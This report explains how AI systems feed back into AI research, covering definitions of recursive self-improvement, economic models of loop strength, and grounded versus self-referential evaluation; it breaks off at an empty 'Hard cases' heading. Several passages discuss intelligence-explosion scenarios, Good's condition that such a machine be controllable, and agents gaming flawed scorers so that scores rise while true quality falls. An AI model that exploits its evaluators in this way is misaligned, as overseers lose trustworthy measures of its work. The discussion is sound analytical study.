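# Feedback loops in AI-driven AI research: which can sustain progress and which can stall it

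## How AI models are built and where AI now takes part

Companies that develop artificial intelligence now use their AI systems to help build the next ones. This creates feedback loops, in which a system's output helps build its successor. An AI model might write practice problems for a later model to train on, or find a faster way to run the training. If the later model is better at the same work, it can help more with the model after it.

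Agents do much of this work. An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps, running programs and reading the results, instead of only answering a question. According to the *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (30 November 2026), agents at AI companies write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

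### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its day. The first step in making one is pretraining. Developers collect an enormous body of text, and a training program feeds it piece by piece to a neural network, which predicts what comes next. After each batch, the program slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to improve later predictions. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. A model trained on poor text predicts badly, and the online primer *Understanding AI* warns that collecting and cleaning good text is much harder than copying the web.

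Pretraining produces a model that continues text well. To make it good at solving problems, developers add further training stages, above all reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the patterns in the successful ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, the grader can be a simple program that compares an answer with the key or runs a set of tests. This variant is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) credits it with a number of recent gains, particularly in those two fields. A task packaged with its grader is called an environment, and developers need a great many of them.

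A full-size training run costs too much to serve as a trial, so researchers test their ideas on small models first. They train one small model with a change and one without it, compare the two, and keep the changes that still help at larger sizes. Experiment compute is the computing power used for this testing, rather than for the final training run or serving users. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI companies often devote a large part of their computing power to it.

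The people doing this work are roughly divided into research scientists and research engineers. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, lists the scientists' tasks as forming hypotheses, designing experiments, interpreting surprising results and dividing chips among projects. Engineers write the code, monitor the runs, fix bugs and assemble datasets. AI has taken on the most work in engineering. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase, according to its report *When AI builds itself* (2026).

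Every stage also needs an evaluator to score candidate changes. The evaluator is often a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with fixed scoring rules. SWE-bench, for instance, gives a model a real codebase and bug report, then checks whether the model's fix passes the project's own tests. The evaluator can also be another language model. Toner and colleagues report that companies use these AI judges on a massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions.

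All of this comes down to three ingredients: algorithms, data and chips. Researchers track the first through algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the computing, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Multiplying it by training compute gives effective compute. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, break the growth of effective compute over the past decade into three yearly factors:

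- computing power per dollar grew about 1.5 times a year;
- spending on hardware grew about 2.5 times a year;
- algorithmic efficiency grew about 3 times a year.

The product is a little over 11, which they round down to tenfold growth a year. The algorithmic factor depends a good deal on how it is measured. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the algorithmic gain in reaching the loss of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, was a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Genewein and colleagues cite another estimate, based on many benchmarks, of about six times a year.

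### Four loops, and a slower one through revenue

Synthetic data is training data that an AI system produces. In one simple cycle, a model writes solutions to mathematics problems with known answers, a program discards every solution that ends in a wrong answer, and the model trains on the rest. The improved model can then solve some problems it could not solve before, and those solutions become new training data. STaR, one of the earlier systems that *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reviews, works this way. Models can also produce the tasks. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, an employee of a frontier company said he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have created alone.

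With automated experiments, agents take over part of the research. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The project measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with one another and recovered 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing. A finding like this completes the feedback loop only if it improves a later model, and Anthropic acknowledges that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

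Search over code and architectures relies more on testing many candidates. A model writes variants of a program or an architecture (the arrangement of a network's parts), a fixed program scores them, and the model builds the next batch from the best ones. AlphaEvolve, one such system from Google DeepMind, has found faster algorithms for matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's computing time. When developers build a faster routine into their training software, the same chips can train a better model, which can then write better variants.

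Code search and automated experiments are easy to confuse, because in both an agent edits code, runs it and tries again. One of Anthropic's tests is an example of code search. With each new release, the company gives Claude some code that trains a small model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Each attempt is judged by its speed and whether it passes those checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The supervision project counts as automated experiments because, although people also chose the problem and the scoring rubric, the agents had to work out which experiment would be informative and what its result implied for the next one. Some tools have features of both.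 Autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, lets agents devise their own small training experiments but keeps or discards each change based on a single number, the loss on held-out text.

In hardware design, an AI system proposes a change to a chip's layout or circuits, engineering software checks that the chip would still work, and a factory makes it. The chip is then used to train a later model, which can help design the next chip. AlphaEvolve has already produced circuit optimizations for production chips. But nobody can speed up manufacturing arbitrarily, as Genewein and colleagues observe, so each cycle of this loop takes much longer than a cycle that involves only software.

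An even slower loop is economic. Better AI models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to build better models. Cunningham and colleagues model this loop partly because it could relieve shortages that hold back the other loops.

The loops act on different factors in the growth of effective compute. Automated experiments and code search mostly raise algorithmic efficiency, chip design raises computing power per dollar, and revenue raises spending. Synthetic data fits less neatly because data is not one of these three factors. It either lets models reach a given capability with less compute or prevents a data shortage.

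### From Good's argument to "recursive self-improvement"

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, described the idea that AI could improve AI long before today's systems existed, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted in his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

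Even if a machine can design a better one, the argument does not establish how much better the new machine will be, or how much harder the next step will be. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing premise as a "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). If each gain in intelligence instead produces a smaller gain in design ability, the sequence of improvements can stall.

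Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, formalized self-improvement mathematically in 2003. His Gödel machine is a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite serves its goal better than leaving the code alone. This standard is very hard to meet because, as Genewein and colleagues note, the machine needs complete knowledge of itself and is limited by Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A recent descendant, the Darwin Gödel Machine, does not require a proof. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes how it modifies an agent's code, tests the result empirically and keeps an archive of diverse versions to build on. This approach is more practical but less certain, since a version that does well on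 the tests may do worse elsewhere.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularized the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and probably coined it. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), his work from 2001 and 2007 described a "seed AI" whose changes to itself would increase its capacity to improve, not just its performance on particular tasks. In a 2008 post, Yudkowsky went further and argued that if people take a process that is good at developing other processes and turn it on itself, it should either flatline or "FOOM", and that progress at anything like a human pace is very unlikely (summarized on the forum LessWrong). AI progress so far does not test this claim directly, because people still direct the research at AI companies.

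### What the phrase means in 2026

In 2026 the phrase spread to company announcements and the press, and people used it to mean more things. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, finds that people agree only that it involves models' capabilities feeding back into improving models. Some writers apply it to any such feedback, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for fully autonomous research.

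"Recursive self-improvement" has several meanings, which can make compatible statements look like a dispute. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) used the phrase for AI "contributing to speeding up" AI research, and reported that Anthropic saw signs of this. In June, Anthropic applied it to a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and added, "We are not there yet". AISI also uses it for full automation. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI announced "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system designs its successor on its own, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies compounds.

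Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, sets three conditions in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*: the loop must be closed, each round must bring a bigger improvement than the last, and friction must not build up. Lambert expects too much friction for the loop to meet all three, and proposes the name "lossy self-improvement" for what AI companies are actually doing.

Technical surveys focus less on speed than on how deep the changes go. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires only that a system take part in modifying itself, keep the modifications and use the revised system from then on. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also requires that the mechanism making the revisions be revised, and that later cycles use the new version.

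Suppose a model finds a faster training routine and its developer uses that routine to train the successor. Under the loosest usage, this is recursive self-improvement. The stricter technical definition also requires a change in how the system looks for improvements. Anthropic's definition excludes this example because people chose the target and ran the project. Salvaggio also questions what the "self" is. In this example one model does the work and another benefits, so the thing that improves looks more like the whole company, including its staff and chips.

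None of these labels settles how fast progress will be. Cunningham and colleagues therefore avoid the phrase as a technical term and define narrower ones. Four ideas need to stay apart:

- **Feedback.** Outputs of a system today return as its inputs tomorrow. Most technologies arguably have some of this.
- **Full automation.** AI does all the research, with no human intervention. This is more than AI being *able* to match human researchers at equal cost, since a company might keep its researchers anyway.
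- **Self-sustaining acceleration.** Progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips.
- **Intelligence explosion.** In the strict sense, capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Many writers just mean extremely fast progress, and a "software-only" explosion is a runaway acceleration driven by better algorithms and data on a fixed stock of chips.

Good's argument moves directly from the second of these to the last, but the last does not always follow. A fully automated laboratory will still slow down if new ideas become harder to find faster than its AI researchers improve. Acceleration could also begin while people are still involved in the research, if AI raises their output enough. Acceleration also need not lead to infinite output. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguish growth whose rate rises without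 limit but stays finite at every date from growth that reaches infinite output by a particular date. In a world with finite resources, the second kind can only be an approximation, because some limit must slow growth before that date.

Each of these loops could stall for a different reason. Errors could accumulate in synthetic data. Agents could run short of chips for their experiments, or a code search could use up the improvements that its scoring program can detect. A new chip takes time to manufacture, however good the model that designed it.

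## When a feedback loop accelerates and when it fades

A feedback loop can run for decades without speeding up progress. Engineers design chips on computers, so better chips help them make the next ones. Yet chip density kept doubling at the same rate only because companies put many more people on the problem. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that maintaining that rate now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Better computers surely helped those researchers, but not enough to offset the growing difficulty of the work.

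The same could happen with AI. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong the feedback in AI research would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, and made a first estimate of its actual strength.

### Research without AI

The basic tool here is elasticity, the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. If 1% more fertilizer raises a harvest by 0.3%, the elasticity is 0.3. If the elasticity stays constant, it works as an exponent for larger changes, so doubling the fertilizer multiplies the harvest by 2^0.3, or about 1.23.

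The model starts from one that the economist Charles Jones built for whole economies. Many growth models of the time implied that an economy with more researchers would grow at a permanently faster rate, and Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that data from industrialized countries contradicted this. For AI, the simplest version of the model is:

new improvements per year = L^λ × A^φ

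Here L is the amount of research labor and A is algorithmic efficiency. The exponent λ shows how much adding labor helps. The exponent φ combines two opposite effects of past progress on new progress. Existing methods can make new ones easier to find, but researchers have usually found the easiest improvements already.

What matters for acceleration is the growth rate, meaning new improvements as a share of the efficiency already reached. With a fixed number of researchers, there are three regimes:

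| φ | Growth rate as efficiency rises | Time needed for each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 (e.g. 0.5) | Falls | 1.41 times as long as the one before |
| Exactly 1 | Stays the same | As long as the one before |
| Above 1 (e.g. 1.5) | Rises | 0.71 times as long as the one before |

With growth below 1, efficiency in this simple model keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as "fizzling out". At 1.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 3.4 times the length of the first, which is an intelligence explosion in the strict sense.

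Estimates for industries from agriculture to semiconductors put φ well below 1. Past studies of software and AI algorithms also found φ too low for acceleration, at least without further feedback loops. Steady progress in these fields has therefore required more and more research effort.

### Adding the path through AI capabilities

In Jones's model, people do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues add AI capabilities to the model. These capabilities depend on algorithmic efficiency and training compute, and more capable AI systems then help find the next algorithmic improvements. Cunningham and colleagues call this path from algorithms to capabilities and back the core feedback loop.

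The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If 1% more algorithmic efficiency raises capabilities by 0.8%, and 1% more capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.5%, the loop strength is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. A single weak step can make the loop weak. If a company had much better models but its researchers could not use them, the 0.5 would become zero, and so would the loop strength.

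Algorithmic progress affects later algorithmic research through separate paths, including the direct effect of past progress, φ, and the core loop. The strengths of these paths add up. If φ is 0.5 and the core loop is 0.4, the total is 0.9 and growth still slows. If φ is 0.7, the same core loop brings the total to 1.1, and growth speeds up with no extra researchers or chips. Whether AI's help is enough to speed up growth therefore depends partly on how quickly ideas are getting harder to find.

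We can think of 1 − φ as the gap that diminishing returns leave and the core loop has to fill. With φ at 0.5, the gap is 0.5, and a core loop of 0.4 fills 80% of it.

The calculation is a little more complicated when a loop passes through several kinds of technology or several companies. In the general theory from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), growth becomes explosive if all the loops together, including economic ones in which higher output pays for more research, overcome diminishing returns.

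In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) independently derived a closely related threshold. Burtsev divides the feedback that reaches the next system by the rate at which research gets harder. The effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if this ratio is above 1 and weaken if it is below 1.

Fast progress is therefore not evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. A company that doubles its research effort will progress faster, but in the simplest version of Burtsev's model the ratio stays the same. Conversely, just above the threshold, the extra growth is at first so slow that it looks like ordinary progress.

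The length of the development cycle also limits how fast the effects of an improvement can grow. However much research a company does, those effects can multiply by at most the ratio in each cycle. If the ratio is 2 and each cycle takes six months, they can at most double every six months.

Burtsev's model also allows for several companies that learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have an internal ratio of 0.7, and each gets another 0.4 from the other's work. Neither would accelerate alone, but together they reach 1.1 and would accelerate. This effect might not show up in measurements from a single company.

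Feedback too weak to make acceleration self-sustaining can still bring progress forward by decades. In Burtsev's illustrative scenario without any feedback, AI reaches a first capability threshold after 24 years and a higher one after 96. Weak feedback, with a ratio that never reaches 1, shortens these times to about 21 and 74 years. Burtsev assumed the strength of the feedback rather than measuring it, so these figures are not forecasts.

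### A first calibration

To use real data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI agents into one quantity, research effort. They assume that all research effort builds on existing algorithms in the same way, whether it comes from people or AI. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration then becomes:

return to research × response of research effort to capabilities × response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency > 1

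The return to research is the proportional gain in algorithmic efficiency from a proportional increase in research effort, after allowing for diminishing returns. When algorithmic progress is steady, this return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. With both estimated to grow about threefold a year, the return is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

The analysis measures capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from results on many benchmarks. Across past models, the score rises about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of 2.72, or about 4.5 points per doubling. The analysis assumes that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency would raise the score by the same amount, so the response of capabilities to efficiency is also 6.5 points per factor of 2.72.

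The remaining number is how much research effort rises with capabilities. For the product to exceed 1, this number must be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra ECI point must therefore raise the logarithm of research effort by about 0.15. The paper gives this as 15%, although the exact conversion is closer to 17%. For instance, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

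The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In an April 2026 Anthropic survey, staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 / 16, or 0.087 per point, which is the paper's figure of about 9%.

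Multiplying the three numbers gives a loop strength of 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or roughly 0.6, so AI feedback fills about 60% of the gap that diminishing returns leave. Loop strength differs from the total elasticity in the earlier condition, which would be about 0.8 with φ at 0.5, but the two measures always cross 1 together. To reach that threshold over the same 16 points, AI would have had to make research nearly 12 times as productive.

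### How much to trust the 0.6

How strongly research effort responds to capabilities is mostly a guess, and the paper reports "almost no evidence" for it. The paper also describes the fourfold figure as very likely too high. That figure comes from people judging their own productivity, and it covers only human work, whereas research also needs experiment compute. Other estimates are lower. METR's survey of technical workers gave 1.4 to 2 times. Kwa (2026), of METR, inferred more than a twofold gain at Anthropic from its report that contributors were merging eight times as much code. That inference assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it.

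The return to research is also uncertain. The estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues cite range from 1.5 times a year for pretraining at small scale to 10 times a year for all stages of training. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out because nobody outside the companies knows how much of the total goes to these agents. Faster growth in effort would lower the estimated return.

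Changing these inputs within the same formula moves the answer a lot:

| Inputs | Loop strength |
|---|---|
| As in the calibration | 0.56 |
| AI makes people 2 times as productive, instead of 4 | 0.28 |
| The fourfold gain applies only to people's work, and that is a third of research effort | 0.19 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows 10 times a year, instead of 3 | 1.2 |

The "third" is also an estimate the authors cite for researchers' salaries as a share of the cost of training models. Combining that estimate with tenfold algorithmic growth gives a loop strength of about 0.4. Most of these combinations stay below 1, but the result is too uncertain to treat 0.6 as a measurement.

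An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. If AI's contribution went from a twofold to a fourfold gain over the last four points, the return over that stretch would be ln 2 / 4, or about 0.17 per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Evidence from November 2026 may change the 9% figure too.

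In a note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, two of the paper's authors, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. However, the paper points out that politics could slow AI down even if the technical condition holds. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition stopped at least 20 data center projects in the United States.

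### Growth spurts

Even if the loop strength really is above 1, it might not stay there, because elasticities change as the technology changes. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration that ends this way a growth spurt.

A spurt can end because AI improves only some of the components that matter. Suppose training a model takes two steps, and AI helps researchers improve only one of them. If the computing costs of the steps add up, overall efficiency A depends on the efficiency of each step as follows:

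1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both steps start with an efficiency of 1, each takes one unit of effort and the total is two. If AI makes the second step ten times as efficient, that step takes 0.1 units and the total falls to 1.1, which raises overall efficiency by 82%. Making it a hundred times as efficient raises the gain to 98%. But the total can't fall below the one unit that the first step takes, so overall efficiency can at most double.

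The loop weakens well before that limit. At the start, a 1% improvement in the second step raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. Once that step is ten times as efficient, another 1% adds only 0.09%. Loop strength is the product of this elasticity and other factors, so it falls too. For the loop to keep accelerating, AI would have to start improving the first step as well.

A component can also have a natural ceiling. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying matrices. If a kernel already runs at 50% of the highest possible efficiency, its efficiency can at most double. If that kernel accounts for half the total computing time, doubling its efficiency raises overall efficiency by only a third. Other algorithms have much more room to improve, and some have already improved by several orders of magnitude.

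Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking an improvement takes few resources. This is often the case for improvements to inference (running a trained model) and to the prompts and tools that get the best work out of the model. Testing a new architecture takes far more resources.

### Picking the low apples

AI agents may also run out of improvements that they are able to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but cannot reach the top of the tree. People pick more slowly but can reach everything. The share of apples still on the tree is:

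λ × e^−(h + a) + (1 − λ) × e^−h

In this formula, λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, and h and a are the amounts of human and agent searching. If the robot can reach 40% of the apples, the other 60% will stay on the tree however long it works alone, but people keep picking the same proportion of whatever is left. This is why a company cannot double its gain by running a good agent twice.

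On this model, it makes sense to use agents until their returns fall to the level of human returns, then go back to paying people. A new generation of agents brings a jump in progress, after which the pace returns to what it was before. In practice, the jumps may be hard to tell apart, because companies release new AI models often and human discoveries give agents new things to optimize.

AI agents can still improve themselves if the improvements they find enable the next generation to find ones that were previously out of reach. Cunningham and Shetty describe this in terms of an agent's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. Growth becomes explosive if each doubling of the time horizon improves the agents' research enough to cause more than one doubling in the next generation. This depends on how many improvements are just beyond the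 agents' current abilities, which is very hard to know in advance.

An experiment published in July 2026 gives some support to the view that returns fall quickly. METR (2026) had agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of performance as quickly as possible. METR estimated from interviews with two leading contributors that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labor, for each further 1% improvement. It then looked for the budget above which people would achieve more than an agent for the same money.

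That budget ranged from zero to about $3,000, depending on the model. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements, but their progress roughly leveled off once spending reached the low thousands of dollars. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that simply running more agents currently adds little to the feedback.

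This evidence comes from six runs on one problem, and the cost of human work is a rough estimate. METR also thinks its setup wasted money on experiments, although a cheaper setup would probably not have improved the agents' best results. The test covers only agents working alone, so it does not measure how much they help people. Companies have since released stronger AI models, and the apple-picking model predicts that these will achieve better results.

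### Training compute and new breakthroughs

New algorithms may also need larger training runs to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others showing that past algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. They illustrate an extreme version with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is algorithmic progress and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further has no effect unless T also increases.

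This would be a serious problem for a software-only intelligence explosion, but there may be a way around it. Companies have been scaling up their compute for years, so they have had good reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for different algorithms.

A growth spurt can also leave AI permanently ahead of where it would have been. In one of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, the feedback ratio rises slightly above 1 and falls back before AI reaches the first capability threshold. AI still reaches it after about 13 years, compared with 24 without feedback. A new architecture or training method could then make more improvements possible and start another spurt.

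### Narrow and broad capabilities

The core loop requires AI to get better at improving algorithms, but not at running a business or treating patients. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which feed back into algorithmic research, from broad capabilities, which affect the wider economy.

Algorithmic progress can accelerate while growth in broad capabilities slows. Suppose the total elasticity is 1.1, so algorithmic progress is speeding up, but each 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency reduces the effect of further gains on broad capabilities by 0.2%. The corresponding figure for broad capabilities is then 1.1 − 0.2, or 0.9, which is below the threshold of 1, so their growth slows.

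Acceleration could be limited to narrow areas if broad capabilities need data that is hard to get. A program can measure whether new training code runs faster, but there may be little data on what makes a good long-term business decision. The authors think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, mainly in areas where results are easy to check, such as software, games and mathematics.

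Some evidence suggests that progress is already uneven. Epoch AI found that AI capabilities accelerated around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But one of its four measures, based on a test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. In that test, models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. Because WeirdML tests machine-learning work, this result is little evidence about business or medicine. But it does suggest that "narrow" could mean only part of AI research.

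The separation might not last, though. A narrow system could discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, or one that keeps learning while people use it. Either would help with the kinds of work for which training data is scarce.

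## Grounded and self-referential feedback

Estimates of loop strength assume that the changes a company keeps are improvements. If a faulty test passes bad changes, the company can spend more every month on a loop that makes no progress.

A feedback loop depends on signals and inputs. Signals, such as a benchmark score or a program's measured running time, show whether a change helped. Inputs, such as computing power, are what the loop uses up. A loop can fail because its signals are misleading or because its inputs run out. Suppose an agent is trying to speed up some training code. If it has too few chips to test its ideas, progress slows and the cause is obvious. If the timing program has a bug, the agent can report one speed-up after another while the code gets no faster.

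Some things serve as both an input and a signal. Human-written text is an input when a model trains on it and a signal when researchers hold it out to measure pretraining loss. An engineer's working hours are an input, and the engineer's opinion of the result is a signal.

### What makes feedback grounded

Feedback is grounded if the score depends on something the system being improved cannot alter. It is self-referential if the score comes from that system or a close copy of it. For feedback to be grounded, the system must be unable to edit the evaluator, and the score must not change when the system's beliefs change. A model that grades its own essays fails the second requirement, even if it cannot access the grading software.

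The difference between grounded and self-referential feedback matters more as models improve. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, does not become a weaker check when a better model writes the code. The same is true of a proof checker. But a reward based on the model's own confidence can draw only on what the model already knows.

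Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a July survey of 1,250 papers, rank evaluators from most to least reliable:

| Evaluator | What produces the score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier, such as a proof checker | Fixed logical rules | Works only for problems stated in formal terms |
| Execution, such as tests and benchmarks | The result of running the program | Wrong programs can still pass |
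| Learned judge, such as a model that grades essays | A prediction of how good the work is | Limited by the judge's own competence |
| The model's own confidence or consistency | The system being improved | Can reward confident mistakes |

The types of feedback lower in the table are less reliable but work for more tasks. A language model, for example, can grade an essay, which a proof checker cannot. In one well-known test, language model judges agreed with people about 80% of the time, though they also tended to favor longer answers and their own writing.

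The strongest demonstrations of self-improvement come from systems with some of the most reliable feedback. AlphaEvolve, for example, relies on programs that score each candidate automatically. Chen and colleagues call the link between reliable feedback and self-improvement a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Reliable feedback might not explain all of the pattern, because reliable evaluators exist mainly in mathematics and programming, where experiments are also fast and cheap, which could itself make progress easier.

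### When a model grades itself

In the simplest self-referential loop, a model keeps revising its own answer with no new information. *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) tested this with three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash). The study ran 144 ten-round sequences on arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection tasks. In half the sequences, the model got one outside check at round three, such as doing a calculation or verifying a fact.

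Without the check, the models changed their text less and less. DeVilling measured this by edit distance, which is roughly the share of the text that differs between one version and the next. It fell 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven, while accuracy on the arithmetic and code tasks stayed flat or fell slightly. With the check, edit distance rose 28%, from 0.148 before the check to 0.190 after it.

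The flat accuracy is more informative than the shrinking edits, since a model that already has the right answer should leave it alone. The 28% rebound shows only that the models rewrote more, not that their answers improved, so Chen and colleagues overstate the result slightly when they write that the check restored "forward movement". DeVilling did not test any flagship models, and larger models may do better.

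If the model also trains on its own verdicts, it can get worse. He et al. trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without showing it the correct answers. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and training rewarded the ones that reached the most common answer. At first this worked as well as training on the true answers, or slightly better. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The researchers tried five such rewards and tuned the settings thoroughly, but even the most stable setup collapsed after about 1,000 training steps. Some versions drifted toward very short answers and others toward repetition, because both can raise measured confidence.

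The mathematics explains why. Let p be the share of solutions that reach the most common answer. If each round of training fully optimized the reward, the new share would be:

new p = k × p / (k × p + 1 − p)

Here k is a number above 1 that depends on the training settings. If k is 3, a share of 40% would rise to 67%, then 86%, then 95%. Real training moves the share in the same direction, but only part of the way each time. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is correct.

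He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. In 22 cases, training only increased the model's confidence in its existing top answer. In the other three, it changed whether the top answer was correct.

Self-referential training can still help when the model's most confident answers are usually right, and it avoided collapse on small datasets. In one test, training on problems the model got wrong even led it to correctly answer two problems it had not trained on. These gains seem to come from using existing knowledge more consistently, which would explain why they run out.

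### Goodhart's law and the wrong target

The rising reward and falling accuracy are an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people start optimizing for it.

Suppose a program's score is its true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. If an agent writes a thousand programs and keeps the one with the highest score, on average half of that program's lead over the mean score comes from higher quality and half from error. The problem gets worse if the agent can learn what causes the errors and produce them on purpose, because the score can then rise while quality falls. Chen and colleagues cite research that found this pattern in learned reward models, where true quality rose and then declined as optimization continued.

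Grounded feedback can also measure the wrong thing. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) describes the loss from predicting text as "grounded, but insufficiently aligned" with how people use models. The loss is computed against real text, but a model that predicts text well may not be very helpful. Human preferences are a closer measure of helpfulness, but collecting them takes human labor. A company can train a reward model to imitate those preferences, but the system can learn to exploit the reward model.

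A second grounded score can sometimes reveal that the first is misleading. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, an autonomous system that spent several weeks post-training a 30-billion-parameter model. Partway through, its development score reached record highs while its performance on an external target did not move, which was the only sign that the development score was misleading. The system then changed its search to treat a high development score as evidence against a candidate. It finished eighth of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard.

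An evaluator can measure the right thing at first and become irrelevant later. Agents might, for instance, keep finding real speed-ups for an architecture that everyone else has abandoned. The measurements would all be correct, so they wouldn't reveal the problem. Chen and colleagues call this "frame lock-in", and the evidence for it is still scattered. In one study they cite, records of earlier failures helped agents make progress but could also keep a capable agent from trying a different approach. Noticing that a question is no longer worth asking is part of research taste. The ranking of evaluators doesn't cover this skill because the ranking takes the question as given.

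### Hard cases

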